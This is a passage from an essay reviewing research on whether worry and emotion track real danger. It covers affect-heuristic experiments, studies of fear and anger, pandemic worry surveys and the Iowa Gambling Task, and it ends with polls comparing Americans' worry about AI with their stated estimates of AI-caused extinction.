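Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 participants, half American and half British. They registered their plans in advance and excluded people who guessed the hypothesis. The table shows how much each text changed the average rating of the attribute it did not describe.

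| What the text said | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed because the low-benefit texts persuaded people that the technologies were less useful but did not make them seem riskier. There were signs of this in the 2000 experiment, where the only two combinations that went against the prediction were low-benefit texts, on nuclear power and food preservatives.

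The failed prediction is the most relevant to worry. People who read a low-benefit text had a reason to think less of a technology, but they weren't told that it was dangerous. If disliking something makes it seem riskier, their ratings of risk should have risen. The experiment is therefore evidence that liking a technology lowers its judged risk, but not that disliking it raises that risk.

Efendić and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that low benefits may not arouse much feeling. In one of the texts, for example, the low benefit was that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration, which is unlikely to upset anyone. The second is that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, because nobody would tolerate a technology that was both. The affect heuristic would still apply to texts that do arouse dislike under the first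 explanation, but not under the second.

As Efendić and colleagues point out, neither the original experiment nor the replication shows that feelings cause the link. The studies didn't measure how people felt about the technologies before and after reading. People may understand "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two scales partly measure the same opinion. They may also infer one attribute from the other. For example, someone who reads that nuclear power is heavily regulated and has a good safety record might infer that the government considers it beneficial enough to justify the effort.

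The only feeling the replication measured was participants' mood. Psychologists distinguish *integral* affect, which the thing being judged arouses, from *incidental* affect, which comes from elsewhere, such as a bad night's sleep. The American participants rated how pleasant they felt at the time, and the negative link between risk and benefit was somewhat stronger among those who felt better. In 2014, Västfjäll and colleagues found that putting people in a bad mood strengthened the link. The two results are hard to compare, because few participants in the replication were in a bad mood and the researchers did not try to change how participants felt, so it remains unclear how mood affects the link.

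Judging something to be risky may also make people feel worse about it. A person who learns that a dam has cracked, for example, will normally feel worse about it because she now thinks it is more dangerous. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a paper about climate change, observes that much of the research assumes that affect drives risk perception. But we would expect feeling bad about something to correlate with thinking it risky whichever one causes the other.

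### Feelings or remembered examples

Even when researchers do change people's feelings, they may also change something else. In 2006, Keller and colleagues found that photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's ratings of risk. The photographs may have upset people, but they also supplied examples of floods. Because of the availability heuristic, those examples could have raised the ratings even if the photographs did not upset anyone.

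Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to separate the two influences by manipulating both. In the experiment, 143 Americans considered 11 causes of death, including stomach cancer, homicide and car accidents. For each cause, the computer randomly chose whether to ask them to list two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and whether to show them a graphic picture, such as a cancerous stomach lining, or no picture. Participants then rated how the risk made them feel, estimated how many Americans it kills each year, and said how much public money should go to saving one person from it.

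The number of examples requested had a small effect. The median estimate was 30,000 deaths among participants who had to think of eight people and 25,000 among those who had to think of two. The median amount they would spend to save a life was $50,000 in the first group and $40,000 in the second. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because the pictures hardly changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average rating was 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without. Stomach cancer is unpleasant to think about even without a picture, and such a small change in feeling can't be expected to change estimates of deaths by much.

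The manipulation of memory had problems too. In about 63 per cent of cases, participants could not think of a single example. Participants asked for eight names might also have inferred that it was normal to know of eight deaths, which would raise their estimates even if they remembered nobody. There is some evidence against this explanation, because the number requested had no significant effect when Efendić looked only at the cases in which participants remembered nobody.

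Efendić also compared people's answers with the feelings they reported and the number of deaths they remembered. Both predicted estimates of how many people die, but remembered deaths predicted them much better. Only feelings predicted how much money people would spend to save a life. This would make sense if feelings mainly reflect how bad a death would be and memories mainly reflect how common it is. If so, asking a worried person which cases she has in mind may be a better way to learn how common she thinks the danger is than asking how she feels.

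The two influences may also work in sequence. In a further analysis, people who remembered more deaths felt worse, and those who felt worse gave higher estimates. The estimated indirect effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and Efendić treats the sequence as a possibility for others to test.

### Fear, anger and optimism

The affect heuristic concerns only whether a feeling is good or bad, but fear and anger are both bad feelings and may affect judgment differently. Early research on mood did not distinguish between them. Johnson and Tversky, for instance, reported in 1983 that a bad mood made bad events in general seem more likely.

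In experiments reported in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) found that sadness and anger had different effects on how likely people thought events were. People tended to give higher estimates for events that matched the emotion they felt. An angry person might therefore think it more likely that a garage will cheat her, and a sad person that a friend will move away. DeSteno and colleagues attribute this to people treating their emotions as information about the world. They also found that strong emotion does not always bias judgments of likelihood.

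Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, made a different prediction. According to their appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion involves a characteristic way of seeing a situation, which people carry over to unrelated matters. Fear involves uncertainty and a lack of control, so fearful people should expect the worst. Anger involves certainty about what happened and a sense of being able to do something about it, so angry people should be optimistic. Anger should therefore affect risk estimates more like happiness than like fear.

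Lerner and Keltner report results that match these predictions, both for people who are generally fearful or angry and for people in whom they induced either emotion. In their largest study, 601 students estimated how likely various life events were to happen to them compared with their peers. More fearful students were more pessimistic, while angrier students and happier students were more optimistic. In a national field experiment with 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether researchers had induced the emotion or people already felt it.

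*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendić and Feldman, 2025) replicated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies in a single online survey. Reviewers had accepted the plan before data collection began. The survey measured how fearful, angry and happy 780 Americans generally were. Participants then rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them compared with other participants of the same age and gender, on a scale from "very much less likely" to "very much more likely".

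Overall, the results looked like those of 2001. When the researchers separated each emotion's effect from the others', fearful people were less optimistic and angry people were more optimistic. But the theory failed for bad events, such as developing cancer, getting divorced or being sued, where anger and fear were both associated with pessimism. Their simple correlations with optimism about these events were −0.28 for anger and −0.36 for fear. Angry people's optimism was about good events, such as winning statewide recognition or marrying someone wealthy.

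Even the overall optimism of angry people depends on statistically adjusting for fear. Angry people also tended to be fearful (a correlation of 0.54), and without the adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic than others (a correlation of −0.15). The adjustment is reasonable because the theory is about what anger does apart from fear. But someone who knows only that a person is angry should expect that person to be slightly more pessimistic than others.

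Lu and colleagues added their own test, and its result also went against the theory. Hope, like fear, involves uncertainty and limited control, so the theory predicts that hopeful people will be pessimistic about events whose outcome is unclear. Instead, more hopeful people were more optimistic about these events, with a correlation of 0.43.

The survey can't show that emotions change judgments, because it measured lasting differences between people. Someone who is often angry may really be more likely to get divorced or be sued, and someone in poor health may be anxious because of it. Participants also compared themselves with others instead of giving probabilities, so a man who rates his chance of cancer as average may believe that the average is 5 per cent or 50 per cent. Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, in which they induced the emotions, would be the better test of cause and effect,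 but Lu and colleagues did not repeat it.

The larger, more recent survey supports the older view that people who feel either kind of unpleasant emotion tend to be more pessimistic about dangers. The evidence that anger makes people underestimate a danger comes mainly from the earlier experiments. Public anger at a company that risks other people's safety is therefore a poor guide to whether the public thinks the risk is high or low.

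### When worse outcomes seem more likely

People may rate a "risk" as higher without judging the outcome more probable. In the experiment on worry described earlier, for example, negative thoughts made a feared outcome seem worse but hardly more likely. In a stricter test, researchers ask people for a probability and vary only how bad the outcome is.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, chose a simple task with an objective probability, so that participants in different groups would not have different knowledge of the world as a reason to disagree. Participants judged an event that someone could control to be more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral.

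Harris and colleagues preferred an explanation based on the consequences of error to one in which fear distorted what participants believed. If a danger is severe and someone can still prevent it, underestimating its probability may lead to disaster, while overestimating it leads only to an unnecessary precaution. Someone unsure of the exact probability therefore has a reason to give a figure towards the top of the range they consider plausible.

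The size of this adjustment follows from the costs. Suppose that each percentage point of underestimation costs *a*, and each point of overestimation costs *b*. The figure with the lowest expected cost is the value *r* for which

P(true probability ≤ r) = a / (a + b)

Suppose the woman below the dam thinks the chance of failure is between 2 and 12 per cent, with every value in that range equally plausible. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, *a* / (*a* + *b*) is one half, and she should say 7 per cent. If underestimating is four times as bad, the fraction is 0.8, and she should say 10 per cent. Her belief is the same in both cases, and she need not be afraid in either.

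This explanation also implies that people will stop raising their estimates when nobody can act on them, because underestimating the risk then does no harm. If fear distorts belief directly, the distortion should occur whether or not anyone can act.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses the estimate. If the woman has already added a margin for safety, an official who adds another will count the severity of a flood twice. The official could avoid this by asking her for the whole range she considers plausible, or by telling her that he will account for the severity himself. If fear has changed her belief, neither step will help, because the whole range will be too high.

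### Arousal mistaken for likelihood

Joachim Vosgerau proposed in 2010 that bodily arousal causes such effects. People who have a stake in an outcome become aroused when they think about it, whether they want it or fear it. They may then mistake the arousal for a sense that the outcome is likely. If so, people should overestimate the probability of both hoped-for and feared events compared with events they don't care about. The error should shrink when people can attribute the arousal to something else, such as strong coffee.

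Vosgerau reported experiments that supported the idea that arousal in general makes an outcome seem more probable. If this were true, a catastrophe would seem likely to people simply because they cared about it, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on stated probabilities. But Laura de Molière and Adam Harris reported in 2016 that they could not reproduce the effect, either by repeating the original procedure or by testing the same idea in new ways. There is therefore little reason at present to think the effect is real.

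The failure of this hypothesis does not undermine the 2009 result on severity, which has a different explanation. It does remove one of the more direct ways feelings could change judgments of probability. Lottery players and football supporters often sound too hopeful, but they may overestimate their chances for other reasons, such as paying more attention to evidence that favors their side.

### Inferring danger from anxiety

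Some people infer danger from their own anxiety. Arnoud Arntz, Michael Rauner and Marcel van den Hout described this in a 1995 paper whose title begins "If I feel anxious, there must be danger". They asked patients with spider phobia, panic disorder or social phobia, and a comparison group without an anxiety disorder, to imagine themselves in short scenarios and rate how dangerous each one was.

The researchers varied whether a scenario contained signs of real danger or of safety and, separately, whether it described the person in it as becoming anxious. Both patients and the comparison group gave higher ratings when there were signs of real danger, but only the patients also gave higher ratings when the scenario mentioned anxiety. This effect of anxiety extended beyond what each patient feared. For example, patients with spider phobia showed it in scenarios unrelated to spiders.

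Iris Engelhard and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2001 in Vietnam veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. These studies used imaginary scenarios and ratings of danger, so they don't show how much real anxiety would change a patient's stated probability. The comparison group's results also suggest that most people do not make this inference readily, at least when they read a description of the anxiety. These results do not justify applying the finding to everyone who worries about a disaster.

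It is sometimes reasonable to infer danger from anxiety. Anxiety is strong evidence of danger only for someone who rarely feels it when she is safe, just as a smoke alarm is strong evidence of fire only if it rarely goes off without one. A woman with panic disorder who is often anxious in safe places should hardly change her estimate of the danger when she feels anxious.

Even someone with well-calibrated anxiety can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the woman below the dam starts with a credence of 1 per cent that it will fail, and sees a crack that is ten times as probable if the dam is going to fail as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. If the crack also makes her anxious, and she treats the anxiety as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, her odds rise to 80:99, or about 45 per cent. But the anxiety came entirely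 from the crack, which she had already taken into account. If the higher figure makes her more anxious, and she counts that as well, her estimate can keep rising although nothing about the dam has changed.

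## When worry does follow real danger

Most of the experiments so far gave people a stated probability for something they had never faced. Worry is more likely to follow real danger when people know the danger well. They may react to cues they have never put into words, as the woman below the dam might react to damp patches on the wall. Their worry would then contain information missing from their stated estimates.

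Researchers can test this by comparing one person's worry about different hazards, different people's worry about the same hazard, or worry at different times, and the results need not agree. Suppose two neighbours both put the chance of a house fire this year at 1 per cent and the chance of a flood at 5 per cent. One rates her worry at 2 out of 10 for fire and 4 for flood, and the other rates hers at 6 and 8. Each worries more about the hazard she thinks more likely, so her worry is a good guide to how she ranks the two. But the neighbours' ratings for each hazard differ by four points, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the second neighbour thinks a flood more likely than the first does. And if both get used to the dam as it decays, their worry will fall over time while the danger rises.

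### Worry and belief in the same people

Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. Respondents rated their worry about various risks, estimated the probability of each for themselves and others, and said how much they wanted action. People who worried more wanted more action, and worry depended largely on judged probability. Experts gave lower probabilities than non-experts did. Baron and colleagues replicated the main findings in a second study of 91 non-experts.

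Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between worry and perceived risk, even when both ratings concerned the same hazard. Sjöberg's paper and Baron and colleagues' paper measured different things, since a rating of "risk" is not a probability. Baron and colleagues' result may also partly reflect some people giving high answers to every question, which would make worry and judged probability correlate across respondents.

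In 2003, Kevin McCaul and A. B. Mullens put the typical correlation between worry and perceived risk at about 0.30 for health risks. If both are normally distributed, a person with above-average worry has about a 60 per cent chance of also having above-average perceived risk. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so above-average worry is only slight evidence of above-average perceived risk.

One group can even worry more than another while thinking the danger less likely. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between the risk perceptions of COVID-19, trust in the government*, analysed 23 telephone surveys in which 23,018 South Korean adults said separately how worried they were about catching the virus and how likely they thought they were to catch it.

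| Age | Worried about infection | Thought infection likely |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 67.9% | 62.8% |
| 60 and over | 74.8% | 39.4% |

The oldest group worried most and thought infection least likely. Their worry made sense, because COVID-19 was far more likely to kill them if they caught it. Worry was a reasonable guide to how much harm they faced, but anyone who used it to infer how likely each age group thought infection was would have ranked the groups backwards.

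Comparisons between hazards also suggest that people's beliefs about familiar dangers follow the death toll more closely than their dread does. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed a classic set of psychometric ratings and found that perceived risk rose with expected mortality but dread did not. Sjöberg reports that average public estimates of annual deaths from various causes were close to the actual figures, although individual answers varied enormously.

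### Worry during the pandemic

The danger from COVID-19 rose and fell several times within two years, and researchers could compare people's worry with official figures. *The changing nature of worry about COVID-19 among the English public* (Rubin, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed 126,882 responses from 73 surveys in England between January 2020 and April 2022. The share of people who were very or extremely worried rose with infections to a peak of 64.7 per cent in April 2020, and fell after restrictions began. It rose again with the second wave in the winter of 2020–21, but only slightly with the third a year later.

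The response to the third wave may have been weak because vaccination had made infection much less dangerous, though people may also have grown used to the virus. If vaccination was the reason, worry that kept rising with cases would have tracked the harm less well. The timing of changes in different groups supports the vaccination explanation. People aged 60 and over, who were among the first to be offered vaccines, became less worried than younger people from the spring of 2021. In the second wave, worry among people with high-risk medical conditions returned almost to its March 2020 level.

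Worry also seems to have responded to the epidemic more than to frightening pictures. Rubin and colleagues found no noticeable effect on worry when the government launched graphic advertisements, some of which showed patients in oxygen masks. People who thought the virus a greater risk to themselves were much more worried. For each step up a five-point risk scale, the odds of being very or extremely worried were 3.36 times as high. If 30 per cent of people at one step were that worried, about 59 per cent would be at the next. However, the scale ran from "no risk at all" to "major risk", so it probably mixed likelihood with severity.

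In South Korea, national case numbers had a correlation of only about 0.1 with both worry and judged likelihood. The correlations are low partly because they seem to compare individual answers with a national total. Most of the variation in worry was between people answering in the same week, which case numbers cannot explain. Even if the share of worried people had followed cases perfectly, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, the correlation across individuals would have been about 0.1. But the share did not follow cases perfectly, since worry did not increase in the last wave, which had the most cases.

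These surveys mostly compared different people at different times. *Stress-related emotional and behavioural impact following the first COVID-19 outbreak peak* (Benjamin, Kuperman and colleagues, 2021) let Israelis answer as often as once a day, and collected 12,125 responses from 4,933 adults over six weeks in the spring of 2020. Concern about infection fell as new cases fell and rose when cases began to rise again, but about a week later it started to fall while cases were still climbing. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between respondents, a higher number of new cases was associated with more concern, but the raw correlation was almost zero (0.01). Younger people were more concerned than older people, the opposite of the Korean pattern, although infection was more dangerous for older people.

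People's estimates of the danger also followed local conditions. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed the same people from March to August 2020 and found that they judged their risk of infection higher when the virus was more common than usual where they lived. Worry and beliefs about the disease could still move in different directions. *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave* reports that people in Taiwan were more worried during an outbreak than in an earlier survey, although they considered the disease less severe.

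People's estimates of a danger can fall as the danger falls and still be far too high. *Longitudinal changes in anxiety and psychological distress* followed a group of Germans through the first three months of the pandemic. Their average estimate of their chance of catching the virus within the next month fell from 38.3 to 18.7 per cent as new infections in Germany fell. Yet only about 1 per cent had a diagnosis at any of the four assessments. Testing was limited, so more had probably been infected, but even the lower estimate was almost certainly much too high.

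Medical Xpress (2022) describes a study that surveyed 738 people twice in April 2020 and compared their impressions of local outbreaks with state data. Those who overestimated the number of cases near them were more likely to worry. This would be expected if real danger affects worry mainly through what people hear about it.

The pandemic is only limited evidence that worry is a useful sign of danger. Newspapers and broadcasters reported case numbers every day, so much of the worry was probably a response to published figures, and someone who already had the figures would have learned little from it. Worry in England also stayed fairly low until the middle of March 2020, although the virus had been spreading abroad for weeks. It rose sharply between 10 and 26 March, but British deaths rose from three to more than 100 over the same period, so the rise in worry came too late to give much warning.

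### Somatic markers

The best-known support for the claim that feelings add something to conscious knowledge comes from the card game described in the first section, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the body learns to react to options that have gone badly before, and that these reactions, which he called somatic markers, steer people away from a bad option before they work out what is wrong with it.

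In the usual version of the game, two decks pay $100 a card but carry $1,250 in penalties per ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card and carry $250 in penalties per ten cards, a net gain of $250. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them, before they could explain which decks were bad. The patients with prefrontal damage did neither. If this finding is right, a feeling can be evidence of a danger that the person cannot yet describe.

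Later experiments weakened each part of this argument. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions in 2004 and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues rearranged the decks so that the good ones carried the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before drawing from the good decks but drew from them anyway, so the skin response may reflect how much is at stake rather than which option is worse. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2005 that similar patients did as well as healthy players when the bad decks did not start with a run of wins. The patients may have had trouble abandoning a choice that had once paid well.

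Emotion may still help people choose well, but the game is poor evidence that people feel danger before they consciously recognize it. The game is also an unusually good setting for learning, because a player typically draws 100 cards and sees each result.

### The emotional oracle studies

In *Feeling the Future*, Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012) tested whether people who trust their feelings predict real events better. In most of their eight studies, they asked some participants to describe two occasions on which they had rightly trusted their feelings, and others to describe ten. Two are easy to think of and ten are hard, so the first group should conclude that their feelings are reliable and the second that they are not. In the *American Idol* study and one weather study, the researchers instead measured how much people trusted their feelings.

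| Prediction | Higher trust in feelings | Lower trust in feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic nominee, 2008 | 71.9% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Box-office ranking of three films | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| Dow Jones index in a week | Off by 480 points | Off by 655 points |
| College football final (knowledgeable participants) | 56.9% | 46.8% |
| Local weather in two days, study 6 | 47.1% | 27.8% |
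| Local weather in two days, study 7 | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Local weather in two days, study 8 | 53.9% | 21.4% |

Pham and colleagues suggest that feelings give people a "privileged window" onto everything they have learned about a subject, including things they never consciously noticed. The results fit this idea. Trusting feelings improved predictions about college football only for participants who knew a fair amount about the sport. It helped people predict the local weather two days ahead, but not two weeks ahead, and it did not help them predict the weather in Beijing or Melbourne.

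The evidence is weaker than eight successes out of eight suggest. All 229 voters in the first study predicted the same nomination, so anything that nudged people towards Barack Obama would have looked like foresight. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different a few weeks earlier or later. The studies of *American Idol* and the football final have the same problem, since each covered one event with two possible outcomes. The weather studies are better in this respect because participants lived in many different states.

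Some of the statistics also overstate the results. In study 6, the percentages correspond to 16 correct predictions out of 34 and 5 out of 18. The paper gives a *Z* of 2.51 for the difference, but that value treats the 27.8 per cent as exact, although it comes from only 18 people. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a *Z* of about 1.35 and a *p*-value of about 0.18. The same correction to the first study raises its *p*-value from just under 0.07 to about 0.19. The evidence from study 8 is much stronger, but no independent replication of the effect seems to have been published.

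Participants in these studies also didn't have to be worried. They judged which outcome felt right, and most of the outcomes were harmless. Even if the effect is real, it supports trusting a knowledgeable person's hunch about a film or tomorrow's rain, but it provides little evidence about whether fear is a good guide to disaster.

### Learning without feedback

Most of the successes involve people who have seen how many earlier cases turned out. Players of the card game see the result of each draw, and people have watched their local weather for years. Pham and colleagues also mention applied research on firefighters, whose gut feelings seem to improve their predictions. A firefighter who senses that a floor is about to give way has been in many burning buildings and has seen which floors held.

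The philosopher Peter Railton builds a general account of emotion on this kind of learning in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). Railton treats affect as a system that learns from experience how probable outcomes are and how good or bad they would be, and corrects itself when events differ from what it predicted. Of the philosophical accounts discussed here, it gives the most direct support to conclusions about likelihood. A simple rule from psychology shows how such learning can work:

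new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the expectation changes. Suppose a harm causes a loss of 10 units and happens at random on one day in ten. With a small α, the expectation settles near 1, the average daily loss. A loss of 100 units on one day in a hundred has the same average, so under this rule the two harms would feel equally threatening. Railton's own account is richer and includes separate tracking of probability and value.

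The same rule can mislead people about rare disasters. Suppose the expectation of the woman below the dam changes once a year, with α at 0.1. After fifty years without a failure, it will have fallen to 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one per cent, of its starting value. In the earlier example, where she thought the annual risk equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, fifty safe years should lower her overall estimate of that risk by only about a quarter. Her feelings would have changed far too much, even though the feedback was accurate. Railton accepts that the system works well only when experience is representative of the future.

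Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would survive to learn from it. People can get feedback on related events, such as near misses and smaller disasters, and a reactor operator's unease about a faulty valve may be well trained. But nobody has had feedback that could train their feelings about whether a run of small failures would end in extinction. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) gives a less extreme example of how poorly feelings can match probabilities when a danger is rare. When the probability of a loss was vague, worry affected how much people would pay for insurance much more than their own probability estimates did, and a 1,000-fold increase in the probability had almost no effect.

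### Emotion as a perception of value

Other philosophers defend emotion as a source of knowledge without claiming that it tracks probability. Sabine Roeser argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that feelings such as sympathy and indignation help people see moral features of a risk, including unfairness and lack of consent. She accepts that emotions can mislead people about facts and that science should correct them when they do. Her view therefore supports using emotion to judge how much a risk matters and whether it is acceptable, but not how likely the harm is.

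Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), compares emotions with perception. On this view, fear presents something as fearsome much as vision presents something as red, and a person may trust the fear unless there is a reason to doubt it. This too is mainly a claim about value, but how fearsome something is depends partly on how likely it is to cause harm. A chained dog is less fearsome than a loose one because it is less likely to bite. Someone who trusts her fear may thus have some reason to think that harm is a real possibility, but she cannot tell from the fear alone whether the harm is likely and mild or unlikely and terrible.

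One objection is that fear, unlike vision, depends on other sources of information. A person fears the dog because she has seen its teeth or heard that it bites, and if what she heard is false, her fear gives her no way to find out.

Michael Brady develops a related objection in *Emotional Insight* (2013). People ask for reasons for fear but not for seeing red, and "I am afraid of it" is a poor answer when someone asks why a thing is dangerous. Brady argues that an emotion is valuable because it holds a person's attention on its object and prompts a search for reasons, which may confirm the emotion or show it to be mistaken. The fear is not one of those reasons, although it may stand in for them when there is no time to look. Fear alone therefore supports no firm conclusion about likelihood or importance. It may lead the woman below the dam to examine the wall, and a crack that she finds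 there is evidence about both.

Brady is concerned with what justifies the frightened person's own judgment. But if a neighbour cannot see the crack in the wall, her fear may be the best evidence he has about the dam.

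## What people's worry about AI responds to

Anyone who wants to use public worry about AI as evidence of danger first needs to know what people are worried about. Most polls measure general unease about jobs, privacy and the speed of change. Few cover extinction, and very few record both how much each respondent worries and how likely that person thinks a catastrophe is.

### General unease

The most recent large poll is by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. The table compares them with polls by Pew Research Center (2026), YouGov (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which published its figures in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All four polls cover US adults.

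| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 | Which of these words describe how you feel about advances in AI? | 47% "concerned", 23% "scared" |
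| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | How worried are you that AI could cost you your job or some of your hours? | 29% very or somewhat worried |

The results depend heavily on the wording. YouGov let people choose as many words as they liked, and twice as many chose "concerned" as "scared". Pew Research Center asks people to compare their concern with their excitement, and reports that the share who are more concerned than excited has risen from 37 per cent in 2021. But the question does not measure how strong the concern is, so someone who is mildly concerned and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is extremely worried. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March how concerned people were about AI, 82 per cent of baby boomers said "very" or "somewhat".

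Americans who use AI every day are about as likely to say they worry about it as Americans overall. In August, 48 per cent of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. People can share these priorities while holding very different beliefs. One person may want the government to keep AI under control because she expects it to escape, and another because he thinks an escape is very unlikely but would be disastrous.

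Questions about jobs come closer to separating worry from belief. In YouGov's poll, 64 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36 per cent of those in work were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. In Annenberg's surveys, adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to expect AI to harm employment over the next ten years (69 per cent against 57), but less likely to worry about their own work (29 per cent against 44). Inferring from worry about their own work which group was more pessimistic about employment would therefore give the wrong answer. Annenberg asked the two questions a few months apart, though mostly of the same people.

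Some people who worry about AI taking jobs can clearly picture it happening. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is losing work to AI: "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks". The image may be frightening him, but he also has good reason to think self-driving trucks threaten his job, and an interview can't show how much of his worry comes from each.

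### Worry and extinction in the same people

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Eighteen per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, point out that respondents might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these. In the same poll, 17 per cent called extinction from AI very likely and 27 per cent somewhat likely. The totals, 46 per cent for concern and 44 per cent for likelihood, are so close that many people may have used "concerned" to mean "I think this could happen".

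Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked about worry and likelihood separately. They surveyed 2,444 American adults online on 14 April 2023 and weighted the answers to match the population. The researchers asked respondents how much they worried in their daily lives about negative effects of AI on themselves and society, and how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50.

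An estimated 72 per cent of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot or more. Nine per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI.

Elsey and Moss asked the same people about their worry and their beliefs about AI, then used a statistical model to examine how each belief was related to worry. The model held constant the other beliefs and characteristics such as age, sex and education. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried much more than others. Those who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely also worried more, but this link was weaker. The belief that AI would become more intelligent than people had the weakest link to worry.

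Elsey and Moss suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, even for someone who expects both. They also suggest that people brood more over problems they can act on. The second idea conflicts with the common view that lack of control makes a danger more worrying, but it fits Saalwirth's distinction between worry and hopelessness. A third possibility is that the question about good and harm covers everything a person might dislike about AI, including extinction.

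The wording of the worry question favours this third explanation. The question was about negative effects on people's lives and society, so it was closer to the question about overall harm than to the one about extinction. A question about worry over extinction might have given a different order. The survey is therefore good evidence that everyday worry about AI is mostly not worry about extinction, but weak evidence about how closely worry about extinction tracks how likely people think it is.

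In a second survey, in June 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction this century. Rethink Priorities reports a median estimate of 15 per cent and a mean of 26 per cent, although the most common answer was around 1 per cent. An estimated 68 per cent of adults worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives.

At least half of adults put the chance of extinction at 15 per cent or more, and only 32 per cent worried more than a little. These are separate totals, so they don't show exactly how much the two groups overlap. But even if everyone in the worried group gave a high probability, at least 18 per cent of adults must have given one while worrying little or not at all. People can therefore worry little about AI while giving a probability that most people would consider alarming for any other disaster.

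It is less clear that those people believed the number they gave. Elsey and Moss, who report the survey in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, warn that respondents may not grasp what different probabilities imply, and that the answers could depend heavily on the wording and the options offered. Someone who has never thought about the subject may choose 15 per cent because it sounds cautious. If so, that person's lack of worry may be a better guide to their belief than the figure.

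The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

Voters who said that AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to name it as a leading issue. About 2 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely and named AI, which is about 7 per cent of those who thought it likely. Among the 73 per cent who did not call extinction likely, about 5 per cent named AI, or 4 per cent of all voters. Because these figures are rounded, the difference between the two groups could be somewhat larger or almost nothing.

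The headline's "don't care" overstates what the poll found. Voters could choose only two issues, and a person can be very worried about extinction but still choose the cost of living because a politician might do something about it. The pollsters' explanation is that AI remains a theoretical danger to people who have not seen it affect their lives. The poll did not test this explanation, which resembles Weber's argument about climate change.

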